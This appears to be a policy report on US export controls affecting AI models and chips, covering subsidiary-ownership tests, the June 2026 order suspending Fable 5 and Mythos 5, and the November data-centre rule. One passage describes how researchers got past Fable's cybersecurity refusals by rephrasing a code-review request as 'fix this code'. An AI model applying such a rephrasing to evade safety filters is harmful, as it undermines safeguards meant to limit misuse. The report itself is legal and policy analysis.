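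Victims of terrorism can also sue. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub by letting the group use their platforms. The companies had treated ISIS much like any other user, and the judges found too little connection between their services and the attack. A model provider that had unknowingly sold API access to a front for a terrorist group would probably rely on that ruling. That defense would be harder to make if logs showed that the model had helped plan an attack.

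## When does a foreign subsidiary count as its parent?

Whether a foreign subsidiary counts as its parent depends on what it is buying, on which list (if any) names its parent, and sometimes on a single share in the company. The Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent bought access to models from OpenAI and Google. They did not need to hide who owned them, as a front company would, because no US law treated them as their parents for those purchases. Nvidia, however, would have needed a licence to send any of them a rack of its best processors, because their parents have their headquarters in China.

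### What the three providers decided

Under OpenAI's policy, access depends on whether the company can supervise the customer. OpenAI has said that nationality alone should not decide access, which in practice means that a customer may have a Chinese owner but may not be located where OpenAI cannot monitor it.

In June 2026 OpenAI cut off API access for users affiliated with Alibaba, whom it suspected of distilling its models, and reported them to the US government. OpenAI disclosed this only after the Financial Times contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. It is unclear whether the suspended users worked for the Singapore unit.

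Kim reported for a Korean business magazine that Google relies on its ban on distillation but concedes that location-based limits cannot fully stop workarounds or unauthorised training.

Anthropic's September 2025 rule bans organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from a country where Anthropic does not sell. The majority-ownership threshold is one part of that ban. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A lawyer quoted by RTÉ expected a modest commercial effect, because many of the affected companies already used Chinese AI, but thought other providers would face questions about adopting a similar rule. Ten months later, OpenAI and Google had not adopted one.

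Events in 2026 don't clearly favour either policy. The exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba took place between May and July, when Anthropic already excluded every majority-owned Alibaba subsidiary. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times investigation, reports that Anthropic admits its ban is hard to enforce and began closing some of the routes around it in early July. OpenAI openly allowed some Chinese-owned customers, and it still suspected people connected with Alibaba of distillation.

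A subsidiary accepted openly as a customer is easier to investigate and suspend, because it has a real name and a contract to lose. But it can also use a frontier model for anything except distillation, and Anthropic objects to that access too.

The disclosure revived a US debate about extending chip restrictions to AI models, according to the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Any such law would need a test for when a foreign subsidiary counts as its parent, and the US government already has three such tests.

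### OFAC's 50 percent rule

The oldest of the three comes from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. Under its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if OFAC has never named the company. OFAC adds the stakes of different blocked persons together, so Americans may not deal with a company if one blocked person holds 30% of it and another holds 20%.

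Control alone does not automatically block a company, except in a few programmes such as the one for Cuba. If a blocked person held 40% of a company and chose its whole board, the company would remain unblocked. OFAC advises Americans to be cautious with such companies because it may list them later. It also forbids Americans to deal with a blocked person through an intermediary, so the company could not lawfully buy access on its part-owner's behalf.

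If the Treasury blocked Alibaba, any Singapore unit at least half owned by Alibaba would be blocked at the same time. OpenAI would have to close the unit's account even though the unit was not on any list.

### The BIS Affiliates Rule

BIS, which runs the Entity List, long took a narrower view. Its restrictions covered a listed company and any branch in the same country that was not "legally distinct" from it, but not a separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS listed that too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary, which could buy controlled goods until BIS noticed and listed it. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it frequently had to publish new rules to catch up with such affiliates.

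The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, replaced this standard with a version of OFAC's. It covered any foreign company owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by parties on the Entity List. It also applied to the Military End-User List, a separate BIS list, and to some of the people and companies that OFAC blocks. It did not apply to the Pentagon's 1260H list, which Alibaba is challenging in court, so it would not have affected the Singapore sales even if they had involved export-controlled goods.

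BIS gave an example in which two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the third company is covered. It is subject to the stricter of its owners' two sets of restrictions, even if the owner under the stricter set owns only 15%.

A listed party's stake of less than 50% counted as a warning sign that called for further checks. If an exporter knew that a listed party owned part of a customer but could not find out how much, it had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exemption. The committee that manages the list could still add companies below the threshold by name. BIS could penalise an exporter that broke the rule unknowingly. An affiliate could ask to be excluded. BIS also asked the public whether 50% was too high.

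Chipmakers thought the rule was too broad. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that the rule risked curtailing legitimate trade and weakening American companies against foreign competitors (SIA, 2025). Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* quoted a lobbyist who feared that American firms would be "tied up chasing ownership records". Kit Conklin, a former adviser to the House committee on China, told Axios that the rule automatically covered some of the worst violators of export law and gave industry the clarity it needed.

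BIS estimated that the Entity List change would bring only about 170 extra licence applications a year, but that figure leaves out most of the compliance work, because an exporter has to trace a customer's owners even to find out that no licence is necessary. The government's public screening list would no longer have been enough, because it would not have included unlisted affiliates.

The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS (2025) suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will return on that date unless BIS acts again. BIS has not yet considered the public comments on the rule.

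Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters that the duty to resolve unknown ownership still applies. This is doubtful, because the suspension covers the amendments to the part of the regulations where BIS added that duty. Exporters still have the older duty not to ignore signs that a listed company is the real customer.

For now, BIS has to list affiliates individually, as it did with Megaspeed's related companies. Listing Apex did not restrict its parent, Alibaba, and would not have done so under the Affiliates Rule either, because restrictions pass only from owner to subsidiary.

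### The headquarters test

The headquarters test has applied since 17 November 2023. It covers any buyer of advanced chips that is headquartered, or whose "ultimate parent company" is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, even if the buyer is not named on any list.

BIS had to restate this test on 31 May 2026 because it had moved it into a rule that it later said it would not enforce. That rule, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required a licence to send the more sensitive advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. A separate requirement for Chinese-owned customers seemed redundant for those chips, so BIS merged it into the worldwide one. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS said in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

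Exporters therefore had reason to ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too. Suppose a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia wanted to buy Nvidia's best chips in early 2026. Malaysia was not yet one of the countries where every buyer needed a licence, and the text that covered Chinese-owned buyers was now part of a rule BIS had said it would not enforce.

However, the law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the requirement for less sensitive advanced chips had stayed in its original section. If the requirement for the stronger chips had lapsed, the Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a licence only for the weaker ones, which BIS can hardly have intended.

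The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion on 12 May 2026. It decided that the press release was a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress before it could formally take effect. The decision probably had little practical effect because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

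Nineteen days later, BIS answered the exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It explained that the requirement for Chinese-owned customers was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never suspended the requirement. In June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement also covers servers and other products that contain the chips.

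The guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using chips they already had until further notice, but did not define the term. It also referred exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations. Greenberg Traurig read that as a possible sign of closer enforcement.

*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues that the year in which the rules were unclear let American firms sell an unknown number of chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. FDD wants the Commerce Department to start revoking access to those chips and Congress to investigate. The exemption for data centres suggests that BIS thought some operators had obtained chips without the necessary licence. But the title goes too far, because BIS admitted no failure and told exporters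 to "continue" applying for licences. FDD's evidence of scale is the surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but American cloud companies were also building data centres there.

BIS used the same test in its November 2026 rule on data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's exemption for American buyers in Singapore and the other newly added countries also covers companies whose ultimate parent is American. One company in a Singapore office block can therefore be exempt while another in the same block is not, because their parents are in different countries.

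### One ownership chain under each test

Suppose A, a company headquartered in Shanghai, owns 50% of B, a Singapore company, and B owns 50% of C, a Malaysian company. Unrelated local investors own the other halves. If C pays out $100 in profit, B receives $50 and A's share of that is $25, so A's economic share of C is 25%.

Suppose A owns 50% of B, and B owns 50% of C. If the Treasury blocks A, B is also blocked because A owns half of it. C is then blocked because B, now a blocked person itself, owns half of C. OFAC applies its 50% threshold at each link and does not multiply the percentages along the chain. If C owned half of a fourth company, that company would also be blocked, although A's economic share of it would be only 12.5%.

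If A instead owned all of B, but B owned only 49% of C, A's economic share of C would rise from 25% to 49%, yet C would no longer be blocked. Economic share measures who profits, whereas ownership at each link is a rough measure of influence. An owner with half the votes can usually stop a company from acting against its wishes, so with 50% stakes, A can obstruct B and B can obstruct C. With 49%, B could generally be outvoted.

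If A is on the Entity List instead, the result under the Affiliates Rule would be the same as under OFAC's test. In BIS's example, a company owned 50% by the third company is also covered, and it falls under the restrictions on an owner whose economic share of it is only 17.5%. While the rule is suspended, neither B nor C is covered unless BIS lists it by name, although a supplier still needs a licence if it knows that the goods are for A.

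Anthropic's threshold gives the opposite answer because it is "more than 50%". A owns exactly half of B, so neither B nor C meets it. Axios described the Affiliates Rule as covering companies "more than half owned" by restricted entities, but the rule's text says 50 percent or more. The difference matters for a joint venture between two equal partners, since each owns exactly 50 percent.

Even if A owns only half of B, Anthropic could refuse B an account, because it also excludes companies whose ownership gives someone in an unsupported country control over them. This could happen if A's half came with the right to appoint B's chief executive. If A bought one more share of B, B would be excluded regardless of its management. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how it would count indirect ownership of C in that case.

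The headquarters test sets no ownership percentage, and its result for B is uncertain. B has its own headquarters in Singapore and two equal owners, only one of them Chinese. If a company can have just one ultimate parent, it is unclear whether A is B's. If it can have several, A is one of them and B needs a licence for advanced chips. Baker McKenzie writes that companies have raised this question since 2023 and that BIS has not settled it. The May 2026 guidance may have prolonged the debate, because it referred in one place to entities that have "ultimate parent companies", in the plural. The result for C depends on the same question.

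The table assumes that A is in Shanghai and, for the first three rows, that the stated agency has also listed it.

| Test | B (A owns 50%) | C (B owns 50%) | Consequence if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC's 50 percent rule | Covered | Covered | Americans may not deal with it without a licence |
| Affiliates Rule, if it returns | Covered | Covered | Suppliers need the same licences as for A |
| Entity List while the rule is suspended | Not covered unless listed | Not covered unless listed | Suppliers need the licences stated in its own entry |
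| Anthropic's "more than 50%" threshold | Not covered | Not covered | No access to Claude |
| Anthropic's control clause | Depends on A's powers over B | Depends on A's powers over C | No access to Claude |
| Headquarters test | Covered if a company can have several ultimate parents | Probably the same | Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips |

Larger stakes remove most of the uncertainty. If A owned 60% of B and B owned 60% of C, A would almost certainly be the ultimate parent of both, so the headquarters test would cover C even though A's economic share of C was 36%. OFAC's test would also cover C, but only if the Treasury had blocked A. If A moved its headquarters to Paris and had no Chinese parent of its own, the headquarters test would no longer cover any of the three companies, but any sanctions on A would still cover B and C.

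A could also keep its headquarters and cut its stake in B from 50% to 49%. This would release B and C from OFAC's automatic block, provided no other blocked person held shares in them. The sale might make less difference to a data centre that wanted to rent chips to B. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of whether a data centre checks who owns or controls its customers, "directly or indirectly". If A still chose B's managers, it would have to appear in those records, even if it was no longer B's ultimate parent.

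## Can the law restrict use of a model or chip over the internet?

Export law depends on what a customer receives as well as who owns the customer. The Singapore unit of a Chinese company receives goods when it buys a rack of Nvidia processors, but only an answer when it sends a question to a model in Virginia. The model and the chips stay in Virginia. From 2009 BIS treated such remote use as a service outside its export rules. In 2026 the US government departed from that position twice, in a June order about two of Anthropic's models and a November rule about computing power.

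### What BIS told cloud companies

The older position comes from advisory opinions, letters in which BIS answers a company's question about its own business. In October 2008 a company asked whether the EAR applied to renting out computing capacity over the internet. BIS (2009) said no, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a customer abroad downloaded the results of a computation, the provider was not the exporter, because the customer got the main benefit. The customer was not the exporter either, because under the EAR an exporter has to be in the United States. So controlled data could leave the country without anyone being the exporter.

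Under the opinion, a provider that sent its customer controlled software or an unpublished technical manual was still exporting it. American providers still could not knowingly help anyone make chemical or biological weapons, and Treasury sanctions still applied. BIS also kept one restriction on remote use. Companies could export certain computers without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. The condition still applied if a cloud company bought the computers, unless the cloud spread its work over so many machines that nobody could tell who was using which. BIS could therefore already restrict remote use in 2009 by attaching a condition to the exported machine, and the November 2026 rule works in much the same way.

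Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. In January 2011 BIS decided that a cloud company needed no licence for foreign engineers in the United States who could see its customers' data, because the company was not the exporter of that data. López-Casero (2011), in *The export control implications of cloud computing*, noted that this seemed at odds with the idea of a deemed export. It also appeared to leave the customer responsible for keeping its data away from the provider's staff.

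BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the letter that comes closest to describing a modern AI service. It concerned customers who used encryption software on an American server without downloading it. Each customer sent data to the server and got processed data back, as happens when someone uses a model through an API. BIS found no export of software, so even foreign governments could use the program without a licence. DeButts (2014) wrote on a technology law blog that the opinion completed the explanation of how companies could lawfully provide such services across borders. But BIS had added that there "may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when.

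Companies have relied on these letters ever since, and all three were still on BIS's public list, *Advisory Opinions*, in 2026. But the letters are not regulations, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 had explained that it could not see what its customers were running. A model provider can read every question, and its own model generates every answer, so BIS could argue that the 2009 opinion never covered such a business.

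### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had to shut both models down for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

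The letter gave no details of the threat. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

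Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If that is right, cutting foreigners off from Fable could not have kept this ability from them, since they could use Kimi. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

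On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, telling Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). He exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but he did not mention Fable 5. For the next few days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but nobody could use Fable 5.

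Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, after eighteen days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after the public had been without it for nineteen days.

The withdrawal came with conditions. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and keep Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Most foreigners therefore still could not use Mythos 5, but now because of a private agreement. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to international partners. It had also trained a new filter that blocked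 the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests.

### Does answering a prompt release technology?

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds for its order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an EAR provision on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a poor basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons.

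Both grounds also require an export. Under the EAR, a company exports an item by sending it out of the United States or by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The department therefore had to show that something it controls passes from the model to the user. Rozenshtein considers whether the weights, the answers or access to the running model could qualify.

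The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the API. A control on weights would affect only the company's foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that it would also bar some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

Access to the running model is harder to describe as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* relies on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. BIS also explained that potential access is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Someone who asks Fable a question sees no weights, architecture or source code. If that person is in the United States and there was no release, there was no deemed export, and the department had no authority to require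 a licence.

According to the essay, the government will probably reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because each answer hands over a little of the technology. Anthropic's own accusations against Alibaba and other companies would support that argument.

The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Companies usually distribute programs as object code, the version that a computer runs, and keep the human-readable source code to themselves. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that a model's answers likewise should not count as a release of the model just because they could be used to distill it.

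The comparison is good, but if Anthropic's counts are right, it understates how common distillation has become. Distillation takes at least thousands of answers, so it would justify controlling bulk collection much better than banning a single question from a Canadian programmer. A distilled model also has different weights from the original, so even successful distillation does not reveal the technology the government would be trying to control.

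A better argument for the government is that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks an answer containing the means for a cyberattack could meet this definition, because some of the equipment and software for such attacks is under export control. The answer is clearly released, since the user receives it. BIS left this argument open in 2014, when it wrote that remote use might involve an export of technology.

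This argument covers only the dangerous answers, but the order named the two models and so also shut off harmless answers such as translations and recipes. Mayer Brown notes that the order did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop or use. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

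Anthropic had a possible defence, which the Harvard essay calls plausible, in the EAR's exemption for widely disseminated software. This defence is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if no part of the model reaches the user, Anthropic has not disseminated it.

The Treasury has a stronger claim to regulate services, since its sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based ones. However, the law behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter, so it could not have used the same procedure.

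Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in a case that might have settled some of these questions. The company is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute and that Fable's answers were protected informational materials. Anthropic was not a party. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had withdrawn its claims after the government rescinded the order, so the case ended without a ruling on whether access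 is an export.

### The objections of defenders and allies

Cybersecurity specialists objected that the order hurt the people who protect computer systems. Anthropic showed the research behind the order to Katie Moussouris, a security expert. According to Elly Rostoum's account for CEPA, the researchers took open-source programs with known flaws, added code with deliberate flaws, and asked the models to review the code for security problems. Fable refused, but asking the models to "fix this code" got past the refusal.

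Moussouris concluded that "the Fable 5 export controls harm US cybersecurity", because defenders find, fix and test flaws in this way every day. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council.

Their objection shows that the order had a downside, but not that the bypass was harmless, because a model that finds a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Anthropic had set Fable's filters to refuse many probably harmless requests as a margin of safety, and the researchers got past that margin. But if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, the evidence does not support the claim that the researchers had unlocked a cyber weapon.

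The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time and could have helped judge the risk, was among the allies who lost access. Like the European critics of the order, Rostoum warns allies against depending on American models. OpenAI also limited the release of its most advanced model that month, citing the White House's concerns about cyberattacks, so a government request could have much the same effect as an order.

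The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government can suspend a widely used model. The finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The time limit would not have shortened the June order, which lasted 18 days, but the written finding would have let Congress see within two days whether the Amazon report supported the claims about it.

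Anthropic does not dispute that the government should have some power of this kind. Days before the letter arrived, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that officials should be able to block models found unacceptably risky after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

### The November rule on data centres

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to some data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs the licence if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of remote computing power to companies that meet the headquarters test for Macau or Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under a US arms embargo. The rule does not restrict API accounts by name or nationality.

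Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of how much computing a chip can do. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their TPPs, so a data centre reaches the limit of 12,000,000 at about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). The National Law Review has made the same conversion for other hardware.

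| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is low by industry standards. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan comes to 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit. A cluster of 758 H100s, running constantly at peak speed, would need more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size of the training runs BIS had wanted to control in January 2025. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time, though they could train smaller models or run existing ones for many users.

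TPP also measures speed rather than the amount of work done. A data centre could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company all year and stay below the limit, but it would apparently exceed the limit by renting out 800 for a single week. Dividing the chips among several Chinese customers would not avoid the limit, which applies to the combined access of all such companies.

Splitting the chips among several buildings does not reduce the total either, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network and operate as one. Three centres in three countries with 300 H100s each would count as a single centre with 900 if their operator ran them as a pool for Chinese customers.

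### How the rule controls the chip

BIS keeps its authority over an American-designed chip after the first buyer takes delivery, and the rule uses that authority to restrict what the buyer does with it. Suppose a Japanese data centre buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and a year later starts renting 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this applies to whoever holds the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them.

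For that operator, a control on the chip has much the same effect as a control on the service. But a chip in an Ohio data centre has never been exported, so the rule does not apply when a Chinese company rents it. The same company may therefore be able to rent 1,000 H100s in Ohio without anyone needing a licence, but not in Osaka. This is odd if the purpose is to keep computing power from Chinese companies, although American authorities can at least inspect an American data centre more easily.

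Under the EAR, a supplier has "knowledge" of a fact if it is certain of the fact or aware of a high probability that it is true. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customer checks, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the limit also counts customers from other countries that help train models for a D:5 company or supply models to it. If a French start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for Baidu, those chips count toward the limit.

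The words about supplying models could cover more than training. Suppose a company runs a model on rented chips in Norway and sells API access to Tencent's Singapore unit. The computing power used to answer the unit's queries could count towards the limit, even though nobody has exported the model and the unit has rented no chips. It is unclear how BIS would measure that computing power, because the same chips would also serve other customers.

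One exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. A data centre may provide any amount of computing power to D:5 companies for these systems if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The chips must be used exclusively for this purpose. ByteDance could use chips abroad to choose which videos to show its users, but the exemption would no longer apply if it also used those chips to train a chatbot.

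### Five countries and a deadline

The same rule introduced a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that applies whatever the chips are for, but exempts American buyers. BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with the agency, according to National Law Review (2026). Holland & Knight describes a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved parties.

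The exemption for American buyers applies only to this location rule. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence if the supplier files its monthly reports, but it needs a licence if it intends to rent more than the limit to Chinese companies. Japan is not one of the five countries, so only the data-centre limit affects Tencent's supplier there.

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to D:5 companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant", though it seems to mean the 12,000,000 limit. WilmerHale notes that BIS also did not identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing without a licence. The threat may simply be that BIS will refuse to let the operator buy more chips, which could be a sufficient penalty for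 a company that has to replace its hardware every few years.

The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, four weeks before the deadline. BIS will decide applications case by case, and the operators have no guarantee of a decision in time.

### Does the restriction apply to past rentals?

BIS also maintains that some rentals before November needed a licence under its 2023 rule on chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country. BIS wrote in its introduction to the new rule that this control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips that such an entity receives or uses directly. By its account, a licence was also required if a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or if it remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

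The old control, as BIS now reads it, depends on a customer's share of the data centre, while the new one depends on how much computing power the customer gets. The two can therefore lead to opposite results, as in these examples of data centres with H100s.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Aggregate TPP rented | Old control, as BIS reads it | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
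| 100 | 60 (60%) | 0.95 million | Licence needed | Not reached |
| 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 6.3 million | No licence needed | Not reached |
| 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 12.7 million | Licence needed | Exceeded |
| 20,000 | 5,000 (25%) | 79 million | No licence needed | Exceeded |

BIS can point out that a buyer can acquire goods for somebody else. This is persuasive when a Chinese company paid for the chips and used a local firm to take delivery, but much less so for an ordinary rental. The 2009 opinion was still on BIS's website, and the 50% figure appears in BIS's explanation rather than in the wording of the 2023 control. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past data centres "contestable".

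The dispute could matter to Megaspeed and its suppliers. If the government can show that prepayments from Alibaba's subsidiary Apex bought the chips, it could argue that Apex was the indirect purchaser and that Nvidia's sales needed a licence, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia. A supplier would also need to have known about the arrangement.

Other companies now have to choose whether to report their own past sales. A server maker that reports itself over a 2024 sale admits to a violation that a court might not recognise. If it stays silent and BIS's reading prevails, it loses any credit it would have received for reporting the sale.

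### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over remote use. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Wise, an export-control lawyer at the firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as it regulates their export, through licences and penalties. Two Republican and two Democratic senators have sponsored a Senate version. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the November rule.

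Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have this power, because Congress would otherwise not need to grant it. WilmerHale adds that BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the bill. That is awkward for BIS now that it asserts the same authority without the statute, and even more awkward for its claim about 2023. But legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt, so the bill does not prove BIS's reading wrong. The data-centre rule is also easier to defend than the June order, because the chips undoubtedly left the United States and BIS has long restricted what foreign buyers may do with exported goods.

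If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Passing the bill would help BIS defend the rule on rented chips, but would not by itself subject API access to export controls. The bill covers remote access to items that BIS controls, and in November BIS removed its only classification for AI model weights. BIS would have to create a new classification before it could use the bill to require a licence for a foreign customer's API account. It might do so through the temporary category that Mayer Brown suggests for models above a stated technical threshold.

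## What must be shown before a name goes on a list, and how does it come off?

BIS can already restrict a single foreign company by putting it on the Entity List, without the Remote Access Security Act. It needs some evidence to do so, but it doesn't have to publish that evidence or defend it in an ordinary court case. The State Department and the Pentagon do have to defend some of their listings in court, and in August 2026 the Pentagon lost all or part of three such cases. For most lists, officials only have to show an association or a risk, not that the listed party broke the law.

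### State sponsors of terrorism

The Secretary of State can designate a country if its government "has repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism". The statutes do not specify how many acts count as repeated support, or how recent the support has to be. When Congress revised the law in 1989, a House committee gave examples of support, including weapons, training, money, safe houses, diplomatic documents and protection from prosecution. The Arms Export Control Act also counts deliberate help to a group that is trying to get nuclear material or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In 2004 Congress added recurring use of a country's territory as a terrorist sanctuary. The definition includes sanctuaries that a government knowingly tolerates, so some of Byman's passive sponsors would qualify.

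None of these texts mentions computing. A government's payment for a terrorist group's API account would count, because it gives the group money, but a government's failure to notice the account would not.

A country can come off the list in two ways. If it has a new government, the President can certify to Congress that its leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, that it is not supporting terrorism and that it has promised not to in future. If the government is the same, the President must report to Congress at least 45 days before the removal takes effect, certifying that the government has not supported terrorism for six months and has made the same promise. Six months is a short time for a country listed for repeated support, and neither certification requires a government to account for its past support.

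Congress can stop a removal by passing a joint resolution within 45 days of the report. The President can veto the resolution, so opponents would in practice need two-thirds of both chambers. The listed government has no right to advance notice, access to the evidence or regular review. It is also unlikely to succeed in court, because a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2002 that foreign states are not "persons" with a constitutional right to due process.

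### Foreign Terrorist Organizations

The 1996 law requires the Secretary of State to make three findings about an organisation:

1. It is foreign.
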